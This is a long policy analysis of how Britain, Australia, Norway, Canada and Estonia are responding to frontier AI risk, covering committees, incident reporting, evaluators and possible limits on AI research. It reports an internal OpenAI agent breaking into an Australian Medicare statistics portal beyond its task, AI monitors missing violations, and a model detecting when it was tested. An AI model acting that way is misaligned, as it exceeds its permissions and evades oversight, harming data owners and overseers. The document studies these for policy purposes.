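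**Partial automation is dangerous too.** If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies must use other AI systems to check the work. An error that those systems miss can carry over into the next model, which may help to check its own successor. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. According to ai-monitor, automated monitoring flags about 100,000 records of their activity, and people read about 50 of them.

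That would matter less if the automated checks were reliable. When testers used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor another model, it missed 19 per cent of the known violations, and 51 per cent when they also showed it the other model's written reasoning. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations look justified, but the two percentages are not enough to confirm this.

**Today's safety methods may not work on much stronger systems.** The directors write that the methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable models. According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, no known technique can fully ensure that a model does what its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85 per cent of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. A model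 that behaves well in those runs might behave differently in real use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Newer models also solve more hard problems without writing out intermediate steps, which gives people less to inspect.

**Governments learn about AI advances late.** Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports another of the directors' warnings, that clear signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun. If so, a government that waits for proof will act too late.

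De Zoete and Burnikell conclude from these points, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, with potentially serious harm. Shortages of chips or training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous experimental results. They also acknowledge that many of their figures come from the developers' own assessments.

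The last admission deserves some weight because OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from appearing far ahead, especially to investors. But they also have reasons to understate an acceleration that might bring regulation, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. METR's estimate is more independent, but it covers one company, and Anthropic redacted parts of the report. The evidence that oversight is falling behind seems stronger to me than the evidence about future speed, because AISI measured some of it directly and it does not depend on a forecast.

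The directors do not appear to have asked for any limit on research. They plan to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. The AI Security Institute had announced this work on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

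Anthropic would be bound by such requirements and has asked for more. Michael Sellitto, its head of policy for Asia and the Pacific, set out the company's proposals in early December. According to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), they include a compulsory wait between training a model and using it to train the next, and a government power to pause training. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days voluntarily, and Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days for everyone. The contrast with AISI comes mostly from the two organisations' roles, since AISI needs every developer's cooperation and has always left political choices to ministers.

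### Burnham's cabinet committee

Burnham announced a response on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees, including Byrne. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he told the MPs that he had needed persuading to give an AI minister a place in the cabinet but was now "extremely relieved" that he had done so. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and he said that the attackers had used AI tools.

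He said he would chair a new AI Cabinet Committee. Its purpose, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. Downing Street named no other members, though Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, is an obvious choice. The balance between ministers who want investment and those responsible for security will probably affect how far the committee is willing to go.

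Byrne's committee can only advise, but a cabinet committee makes decisions that bind the whole government. It consists of ministers and usually meets in private. Burnham's could decide what an AI bill contains, increase AISI's budget or set Britain's position in a negotiation. Trump's Super Intelligence Force also includes senior members of the government, but it reports to Trump, who can ignore it, whereas Burnham chairs his committee himself.

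The cabinet committee can't order a company to stop training. The human rights committee found that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block them. Ministers would need an Act of Parliament to create that power.

Burnham gave MPs four principles:

- Control at every level: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
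- Independent verification: outside experts, who might work inside the laboratories, check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI for good: governments maximise the benefits and keep powerful models in the hands of "good actors".

Byrne said that these echoed much of his committee's report. Transparency and verification closely match gaps III and VI. But Burnham announced no regulator, no right of access to models and no power to pause training. The cyber security and resilience bill he promised to pass covers essential services such as hospitals and water companies, along with data centres and IT providers. All of these organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which would help the victims of a rogue agent more than it would restrain the company that trained it.

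The principle of control could still become a limit on research. Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense gives people no point at which to intervene, so a government that took "control at every level" literally would have to forbid it. Burnham did not say he would do so. A company could read the principle as requiring only good monitoring and an off switch, and continue automating its research.

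Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of METR's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the companies themselves had told him intervention was needed. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. His reply did not settle Byrne's question, because a company can want intervention and still object to publishing its own data.

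### The G20 plan and the limits of British influence

Burnham's main plan is international. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, and he wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. They will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. The Commons committee had asked for more detail. It wants the government to publish its negotiating priorities and milestones, and name the ministers responsible, within three months, by mid-February.

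Burnham accepts that the world must act before the Manchester summit. Sellitto thinks models might train the next generation without human oversight as early as 2027 if nobody intervenes. On that forecast, a compact signed in late November would come at about the same time as the event it was meant to prevent, and governments would still have to turn it into law.

Few people think Britain could slow frontier research by itself. When two Anthropic researchers warned in September that AI could kill everyone, the Cabinet Office said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Britain also relies on the companies it would be restraining. In July another group of MPs, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that the country might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology, and gave America's restrictions on some AI models as an example. *Government must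 set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, published by the committee, describes a risk of losing access "at the whim" of partners. If a British government ordered an American company to pause, British hospitals and banks might be the first to lose access to the company's model.

Access to the British market gives ministers some leverage. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there (*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). That could work for a light obligation. A company would probably file a safety report to keep its British customers, but it would be much less likely to suspend a training run in Texas for the same reason.

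Those who think Britain can matter anyway usually point to AISI. It has far more money than its American counterpart, and developers have often let it test models before release. Burnham has now offered AISI's help to other countries. A government that doesn't trust the developer or Washington to tell it whether a model is dangerous could ask AISI instead.

Keeping that expertise useful will be difficult. On 1 December AISI described its hardest cyberattack test so far, a simulated company network called "Zero Energy" that had taken five months to design, build and secure. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, and AISI said that the test was solved the first time its staff used it. The network had no human defenders, and the testers had removed the usual safeguards,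 so the result doesn't mean that the model could break into any real company. AISI now needs a harder test, which models may also solve soon.

Britain can also bring people together, as it did at Bletchley Park in 2023. Robert Booth of The Guardian, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, compares the role Burnham wants with Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Tom Ough of UnHerd thinks it reflects poorly on Burnham that he took so long to become interested, but sees a real chance for Britain to gain leverage if it builds on open-weight models and greatly expands its data centres. Doing so would also add another competitor to the AI race.

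In Macmillan's time, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a treaty on nuclear tests, but Trump has dismissed international guardrails and says a strong president is the only one AI needs, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The G20 works by consensus, so he could block the compact or weaken it until it required nothing of American companies. An agreement on testing methods and incident reports might still be possible, because no one would have to give up a lead. A joint slowdown would need both Washington and Beijing to change their minds, and British diplomacy could help only if they were already inclined to.

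The Commons committee anticipated this and told ministers that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham has set a date for the Manchester Compact but not for an AI bill.

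## Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

The Australian government moved faster than the British one, promising a law on frontier AI 29 days after a parliamentary committee sent its first advice. But the Australian committee had asked for less than the Commons committee. It wanted independent checks, quick incident reports and early access for the security agencies to new models. It does not appear to have asked for a power to pause training, which the Commons committee had proposed, and it wanted companies to do more of their training in Australia.

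### An inquiry with a broad mandate

Government policy was already changing when Parliament set up the committee. Labor Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a speech on 15 July 2026 that the law firm Baker McKenzie considers a significant shift (*Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). His government planned mandatory standards, now known as the Australian AI Standards, and expected to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). Albanese did not say at first who would have to follow the standards. A single legal framework for AI across the whole economy had already been ruled out.

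The opposition Liberal–National Coalition proposed the committee. Labor agreed, and both houses voted for it on 20 August. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026), three opposition spokesmen said that AI posed "moral, strategic and economic challenges" and that the committee would study its effects on national security, productivity, competitiveness and living standards. The committee was also to examine copyright, the adequacy of existing laws, and data sovereignty (where Australian data is stored and who controls it), but Parliament had not asked it to consider whether Australia should limit AI research.

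Labor's Jo Briskey chaired the committee, with Liberal senator Jonno Duniam as her deputy, and it had until 30 November to report. According to a petition on the website of the campaign group GetUp, the public had only 16 working days to send submissions. The petition's author noted that the committee had only one independent member, Kate Chaney, and suspected that the two main parties had already settled the findings. There is no proof of that, but the government had announced its standards before the committee existed, so members were largely advising on the content of a law that ministers already intended to pass.

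The short timetable had an advantage, because the government took until April 2026 to respond to a Senate committee's report on AI from late 2024.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, had been assigned to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into the statistics portal, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public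 data.

OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records or deleted anything. Albanese called the direct consequences minor, although iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories.

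The long silence afterwards did more political damage. OpenAI first contacted the Australian authorities 83 days after the break-in. The company took up to 54 days to find the incident, which it had documented by 12 August after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took at least 29 more days to send an email. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only the second delay. OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its agents to shorten the first.

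The government was slow too. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in nine days after the email arrived. Any law on incident reports would therefore need to name an office that reads them at once.

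OpenAI had known about the break-in for at least eight days when Parliament voted to set up the committee. The public learned of it only in late September, after the deadline for submissions, so most of the written evidence could not have addressed the incident that came to dominate the inquiry.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave evidence in early October. The company's monitoring had missed the break-in for weeks. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), Kwon repeated OpenAI's apology and said it had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet. He also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of such incidents. Under these arrangements, the company still decides whether to stop a training run.

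### The October letter and the government's plan

On 12 October, Briskey and Duniam sent Albanese the committee's early advice. They wanted the government to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report their safety findings and any incidents. Companies that deploy frontier models and agents in Australia would have to track incidents themselves and report them by clear deadlines.

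Under another condition in the letter, companies that train frontier models in Australia would have to give early access to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays an ABC News report. Members also asked the government to immediately review how it protects its own data and to monitor the risk of people using AI to develop biological weapons.

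Ministers announced their plan on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), written by a law firm, lists six duties for frontier companies:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of those models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
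- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The ministers did not specify the size of the penalties, a starting date or a threshold for deciding which companies are covered. They described frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. A company with the world's fifth-best model could not tell from this description whether the law would apply to it, and a model that qualified might stop qualifying within months as better ones were released.

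On the same day, the government released and accepted all 18 recommendations from its agencies' separate review of the Medicare incident. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Unlike in most hacking cases, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone meant the model to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that no company should be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

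The government wants the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department, to carry out the evaluations. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the qualified people would come from and how anyone would know they could do the job.

### What the final report recommends for frontier companies

The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, came out around 24 November, two weeks after the government announced its plan. Its 46 recommendations range from workplace monitoring to electricity for data centres, and the first nine or so matter most for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a risk-based framework for developing and deploying AI systems, with penalties for companies that do not comply.

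The committee wants embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities, similar to what Amodei had proposed in September. Evaluators with that access could watch a training run in progress or examine a model that the company never plans to sell, which outsiders who test only the finished product cannot do. The government has so far promised independent evaluation of models, which a company might satisfy by lending a model to testers for a week.

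Even embedded evaluators might have missed the Medicare break-in. OpenAI's own employees took weeks to find it among billions of runs, and a few evaluators could not have read all those records either. They could have been more useful by checking the controls beforehand, for instance by asking why an agent without the usual safeguards could reach government websites.

The committee recommends clear deadlines for reporting incidents, as it did in October. It also wants to extend what Australian law calls limited-use protection. If the law required a company to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to penalise the company. They could still investigate independently and penalise it based on what they found.

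Suppose a developer reports that its agent has entered a hospital's server. The regulator could not use the report as grounds to fine the company, but it could obtain the hospital's records and rely on those. This protection removes one reason to keep quiet, so officials can warn other hospitals sooner. But a company might report quickly to protect itself, then argue that everything the regulator later discovered came from the report. Parliament would need to specify how investigators can show that their evidence is independent.

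The government's November plan did not address limited use, although its review had suggested exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Ministers are considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. If a report could lead to a prosecution, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible, so the protections and penalties need to be compatible.

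Companies that train outside Australia could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. An American company might, for example, let British evaluators into its offices and have Australia accept their findings, so that it would not have to host a separate team from every country. But Australia would then depend on the access and candour of foreign institutes. The British institute still needs a developer's consent to test a model, and the American centre has stopped publishing its safety reports.

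The main frontier provisions fall in the upper three rows of the scale from the use of a system to the research behind it.

| Provision in the committee's advice | What it acts on | In the government's November plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability when AI agents do people's work | Use | Partly, through possible criminal offences |
| Incident reports by a deadline | Use; training and internal deployment | Yes, but with no deadline yet |
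| Embedded evaluators | Release; training and internal deployment | Independent evaluation only |
| Early access for security agencies to models that companies train in Australia | Release; training and internal deployment | Not among the six duties |
| Licences for large data centres | Training, through the supply of computing power | The government was planning data-centre standards separately |

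All of these are ordinary regulation. The early-access condition comes closest to a limit, because a company that refused it presumably could not train in Australia, though it could still train the same model elsewhere.

### Why the committee proposed no limit on research

Published accounts of the October letter and the final report do not mention a pause, a cap on compute, a restriction on recursive self-improvement or a power for the new regulator to halt training. Members may have discussed and rejected these ideas, but the accounts do not show that they did.

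Press coverage of the evidence does not mention any witness who asked for a pause either, though one of the many people who wrote to the committee may have done so. The Queenslander's *‘Narrow’ view of AI costing Australians, inquiry told* (2026) reports that witnesses from data-centre companies and trade associations were worried instead that people misunderstood their work. The Australian Academy of Science proposed in its *Submission* that the government spend A$200 million a year for ten years on high-performance computing.

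The members' aims probably mattered as well. Their report supports data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies involved, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. A cap on training would have worked against that. The public complaint about the Medicare incident was that an agent had entered a government system and nobody had told the government. Reports and outside checks address both problems without slowing research.

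Albanese showed little interest in a pause. "You can't turn it off and pretend it isn't happening," he said on 10 November, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). His defence minister, Richard Marles, said AI was not a technology "that we can run away from". Both remarks argue against abolishing AI, but neither addresses a temporary halt to one dangerous training run, which would leave existing systems in use.

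The committee also recommended a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. It had told Albanese in October that such a body could quickly review new regulation, so Parliament could use it to discuss limits on research later without setting up another inquiry.

Senator Pocock, a member concerned about copyright, took the most restrictive position on AI training. In a dissenting report, the senator argued that AI companies should have to ask permission before using people's work, and opposed requiring creators to opt out. The senator also wanted no changes to copyright law for three years while the authorities enforced existing protections. The majority wanted companies to pay for Australian content and negotiate with rights holders they could identify, but did not expressly recommend that companies obtain permission first.

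Webb and colleagues consider copyright critical to whether companies will train AI and invest in data centres in Australia. Three years without reform could therefore keep some training runs out of the country, though companies could still do them in places with looser rules. The dissent has at least 294 numbered paragraphs, so it probably covers more than copyright, but its position on frontier safety has received little attention.

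### What Australia could limit by itself

Most frontier training takes place abroad, so Australia's main source of influence is access to its market. The ministers said their rules would apply to all frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia". If Parliament passed the duty to maintain security controls at every stage of development, a company in San Francisco would have to secure its training runs there to keep its customers in Sydney. The duty could therefore cover internal models like the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

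This influence is limited, as Britain's is. A company that earns 2 per cent of its revenue in Australia might leave rather than accept a three-month delay to its next model, because the delay would also affect the other 98 per cent. The academy told the committee that local researchers and companies had already lost access to the world's most advanced models in June, when the United States restricted them to its own nationals. The interruption was brief, but the academy warned that nobody could predict how long the next one would last.

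The committee heard similar evidence about foreign export controls and recommended more support for adapting models whose weights are public. These models would keep working if an American company withdrew. They are also harder to regulate, because a developer with no business in Australia has little reason to give evaluators access or pay a fine.

Data centres give the government more leverage, because a company cannot move a building. The committee's proposed licence covers power, water and location, but its report does not specify who would need one or who would issue it. A later government could add a condition on how the chips are used, such as a limit on the share that runs automated AI research, though nobody appears to have proposed this. Companies would have the most bargaining power before building, when they could still choose another country, and Australia would have the most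 once the chips were in place. A government that planned to add such a condition would do better to announce it early, since a reputation for changing terms afterwards would discourage future investors.

The report also asks the government to consider making large projects reserve some computing power for public uses. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10 per cent reserve would leave the owner 90,000. The reserve would not limit research much if the owner could rent another 10,000 in Malaysia or Texas. The Australian Academy of Science welcomed the idea but complained that the report did not say how the country would pay for public computing. The academy's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposed a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies and data-centre operators.

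The "failure to prevent" offence could influence research abroad in another way. If OpenAI continued training a model in a sandbox it knew leaked, a prosecutor might argue that stopping the run was a reasonable step. A company that feared this argument might pause training voluntarily. But the offence would apply only after a model had done harm, and Australia would need leverage over the company to enforce a conviction. It has leverage over OpenAI because the company is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney.

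## Norway's expert group, Canada's council and other national bodies

Norway has asked eight experts about AI and national security, whereas Australia put its questions about AI to legislators. Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance announced the group on 13 November 2026 and wants recommendations by 1 March 2027, as Teige reports in *Norway Weighs AI Threats* (2026). The group's leader is Olav Lysne, a professor at OsloMet university and director of the research centre SimulaMet. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, named an AI council in October 2026, and his government is promoting an international board to monitor the technology.

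### What Norway wants to know

The ministry announced the group in a press release, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026). The ministry wrote that the rapid development of AI brings new opportunities but also new threats, and that the group will assess the consequences for "fundamental security interests". According to Jørgenrud's *Skal forberede Norge på KI-trusler* (2026), the government takes the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to technology that gets completely out of control.

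These resemble the two dangers in the Gladstone plan, weaponisation and loss of control, which call for different remedies. A government can make biological weapons harder to build by keeping certain models from the public or by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. Loss of control can begin before a model is released, as it did with OpenAI's agents, so experts who take it seriously also have to consider training and internal deployment.

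The ministry's summary of the task leaves the group free to advise on limiting AI development but does not require it. Because the group is assessing consequences for Norway, it could list preparations, such as backup systems for the electricity grid and faster detection of new diseases, without addressing the companies that build the models. It could also conclude that no preparation would be good enough against a system that nobody controls, and that Norway should therefore press for slower development abroad.

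Norway's Security Act already lets the cabinet stop a planned or ongoing activity that poses more than a negligible risk to national security interests. The cabinet used this power in 2021 to block the sale of an engine factory in Bergen to a Russian-controlled company. If Lysne's group found that some training runs threaten those interests, ministers might be able to stop such a run in a Norwegian data centre without a new law. But a court could well doubt that Parliament meant the power to cover a danger so hard to prove, and the Act would not apply to training abroad.

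Norway could also write stricter rules of its own. Jørgenrud asked Torgeir Micaelsen, the digitalisation minister, whether the country might go further than the European Union's AI Act. Norway is not a member of the EU, but it adopts most single-market rules through the European Economic Area. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so a Norwegian cap on research would have to go beyond it. The government would probably defend such a cap on security grounds.

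### The group's time and sources

Lysne's group first met on the day it was announced and has 108 days, including Christmas, to complete its work. That is slightly less than the 120 days given to Trump's Super Intelligence Force and nearly twice what Newsom gave California's agency. The group can assess existing evidence in that time but can hardly produce much of its own.

The experts can draw on earlier Norwegian work. Lysne has led state committees on digital vulnerability and on national control of infrastructure, according to Jørgenrud's *Lysne får hasteoppdrag om KI-trusler* (2026), so he knows the problem of a country depending on systems it does not own, which Norway also faces with frontier AI. Concern about loss of control also predates the group. *Generative artificial intelligence in Norway*, by the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), which advises parliament and government,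 describes AI as increasingly powerful but harder to understand and control. In a document from the Norwegian parliament, members from two left-wing parties cited the board's 2024 report and named misuse, unintended incidents and loss of control as a major risk.

Norway lacks its own access to the most capable models, and Britain may be able to help. The day before the group's appointment, Micaelsen and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, agreed that the AI Security Institute and its partner, AI Norway, should share what they know about testing and about advanced systems' capabilities and risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The ministers committed only to exploring this cooperation, so Lysne's group may see little of it by March.

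The same statement shows why a Norwegian government might hesitate to limit training. The two countries want to speed up their cooperation on computing infrastructure, and the ministers list secure digital infrastructure and clean energy among the countries' strengths. Like Australia, Norway would have the most leverage over training if companies built large data centres there, but limits could then drive that industry away.

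The group's advice will go into a new national AI strategy and a revised national security strategy, both planned for the first half of 2027. If the advice arrives on 1 March, the government will have at most four months to use it. In October ministers were already working on a strategy for AI safety, while researchers warned them of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats, according to Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026). Officials may therefore have drafted a good deal before the experts report, and a recommendation that fits the draft would be easier to adopt than one that requires a change of direction.

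Norway will have another use for the advice in 2027, when it chairs the digital cooperation of the Nordic and Baltic countries. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Micaelsen told his colleagues in Copenhagen on 6 November that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's main priority as chair. A developer would find it harder to ignore eight countries asking for the same incident reports than Norway alone. But the ministers at that meeting agreed that the region relies too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services, so it would be as exposed as Britain in a dispute with one of them.

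### Carney's council

Carney named his council on 5 October 2026. It brings together researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders to advise the federal government on AI, according to Kervin's *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI* (2026).

The council's mix of executives, investors and researchers suggests that growth will take up much of its work. Executives and investors know what it costs to build AI companies and why promising ones leave for the United States. "Researchers" is less clear, because it can mean people who train large models or people who look for dangerous behaviour in them. A council with three of the second kind would give very different advice from one with none, though the same description would fit both. As on Trump's science council, a limit on research could cost some members money, so their advice would be easier to judge if they had to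 publish their investments.

The Canadian government's spending on safety has so far been modest. On 3 December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced 2 million Canadian dollars for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Karadeglija, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*, 2026). The money is for research on cyber defence, including making AI agents more secure and detecting new threats earlier. Better security might help prevent another escape like OpenAI's, but the sum is tiny by the industry's standards.

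Solomon spoke days after an apparent attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an online export-control system. He declined to discuss the investigation but said that attackers use AI to find existing vulnerabilities, which has increased the pace and scope of attacks, and that AI also helps defenders.

### A stability board for technology

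Solomon also said the world needs a global AI safety board "very quickly". He and Carney have been promoting a "global technology stability board" to other governments, but it does not seem to exist yet. When reporters asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, Solomon said only that Canada was working with its allies.

Carney's model is the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international financial bodies. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018, which probably explains why he chose it. The board cannot fine or close a bank. Its members agree on standards, write them into national rules and review one another's progress, so a country that falls behind mostly risks embarrassment.

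Solomon has not described how an AI version would work. The right-hand column below is one way to carry over the financial board's methods.

| Task | What the Financial Stability Board does | What an AI board could do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | Members monitor the world's financial system. | Members share test results and reports of incidents. |
| Choosing whom to watch | The board lists, each year, about 30 banks whose failure could damage the whole system. | The board lists developers whose models could do widespread damage. |
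| Setting requirements | Listed banks must hold extra capital. | Listed developers must have stronger safeguards before they train larger models. |
| Enforcement | National regulators apply the rules, and other members check on them. | National regulators apply the rules, where the law lets them. |

The capital requirement shows how such a board could slow a company down without ordering it to stop. If a bank has $10 billion of capital and must hold capital worth 10 per cent of its loans, it can lend up to $100 billion. If the requirement rises to 12.5 per cent, it can lend only $80 billion unless it raises more capital. Similarly, if a developer's safeguards determined how much computing power it could use for automated AI research, it could expand that research as soon as its safeguards were good enough.

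The comparison has two weak points. Regulators can measure a bank's capital in dollars, but there is no agreed unit for the quality of a safeguard. Bank supervisors also had legal powers long before 2009, and the new board helped them coordinate their use of those powers. Most governments have no right to examine a frontier model, so an AI board would have to persuade its members to create such powers before it could coordinate them.

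The board's membership would matter as much as its design. The Financial Stability Board includes both the United States and China. If Canada's allies set up a board without China, American companies could object that its standards held back only one side. If they invited China, they would have to decide how much to reveal about their models' weaknesses. Norway's prime minister compared his own proposal to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). A body like that would go further than a board that relies on peer pressure, because the agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. But a board that relies on peer pressure asks less of governments, so they could probably set it up sooner.

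Several European governments also want international action. At an EU ministers' meeting in Brussels on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister said that the EU should take a common position and start work on a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary had earlier proposed placing external evaluators in frontier laboratories. But Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, said that Europe needs to catch up with the leading developers, and his Polish counterpart called for more investment. A country that hopes to catch up may welcome a limit on the leaders, but it will want its own companies to have time to grow before the limit applies to them. The ministers were stating their own positions, not the advice of expert bodies.

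### What to look for before a group reports

None of the Norwegian, Canadian, Estonian or earlier Australian groups is known to have been asked about limiting AI research. The wording of their remits still affects how easily they could give such advice. In 2024 the Australian government asked a temporary group of experts in law, ethics and technology about testing, transparency and accountability for AI in "legitimate, but high-risk settings", according to the Australian Government's *New expert group will help guide future safe and responsible AI* (2024). That phrase assumes the use is legitimate, so the group was left to advise only on how to make it safe. Lysne's group has more freedom, because an AI system could threaten fundamental security interests at any stage.

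However, a broad question makes it easier to give vague advice. Another fast-working Norwegian group, which looked at AI and elections in 2024, had a much narrower task: to gather experience from that year's elections and recommend measures that Norway could put in place before its 2025 general election, according to the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development's *Expert group*. The concern, according to Regjeringen.no's *Mandate for a fast-working expert group*, was that people find it increasingly difficult to tell what a human has made from what AI has made, and that many use AI tools as a source of information. Anyone could check after election day whether the government had acted in time. Advice on loss of control has no such date, so Lysne's group would help ministers by naming the events that should trigger each measure, such as a model copying itself to servers outside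 its developer's control.

Estonia's government started its AI council, Eesti.ai, with five men from technology and business under Markus Villig, the founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt. Burns objects in *Eesti vajab paremat kui praegune tehisaru nõukogu* (2026) that none of them was an AI researcher or worked on the ethical and legal side of AI. The council said on its website that it would add more experts later, which she took as a sign that expertise was an afterthought. She also criticised the aim of doubling the Estonian state's revenues by 2035, asking who would benefit and who would bear the risks. The first five members did not include Jaan Tallinn, one of the country's best-known technologists, who has called for stronger AI regulation for years.

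Company founders may still be the right people to say how a small country can use AI, and a council with that aim has no particular reason to study limits. But a government could later mistake the council's silence on limits for advice against them. This risk is lower for Carney's council because it has included researchers from the start.

Publication affects how much weight the advice carries. Norway required its committee on AI in higher education to deliver a report by 1 October 2026 in the form of an NOU, according to Digi.no's *Regjeringen med eget utvalg for KI i høyere utdanning*. An NOU appears in the government's series of public reports, and ministries normally invite comments on it, so everyone can see which recommendations they later ignore. A fast-working group does not automatically produce an NOU. Some of what Lysne's group learns about weaknesses in Norwegian defences may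 have to stay secret, but the ministry could publish the recommendations and put those details in a secret annex. Readers could then see whether the experts had rejected limits on AI development or never discussed them.

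## How a limit on AI research could be measured and enforced

An expert group that recommends a limit on AI research also has to name something an inspector can measure. The five instruments discussed most often are each based on a different quantity.

| Instrument | What officials would count | Who would report it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | Operations in a training run, in FLOP | The developer and the data centre's owner | Stops large models whether or not they are dangerous |
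| Cap on automated research | Chips or working time that go to AI systems doing AI research | The developer | Slows useful research along with the risky kind |
| Approval at set capability levels | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | The developer and outside evaluators | Delay, and heavy demand for a few experts |
| Temporary halt | Whether a defined kind of work has stopped | The developer and the data centre's owner | Lost time, and perhaps a lost lead |
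| Duty to move resources to safety work | Share of chips or staff working on safety | The developer | Fewer resources for new abilities |

### A ceiling on training compute

Training compute is the easiest of these quantities to check from outside. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), frontier models depend on so much computing power that a government can oversee them through the hardware, by controlling where chips go or requiring changes to their design.

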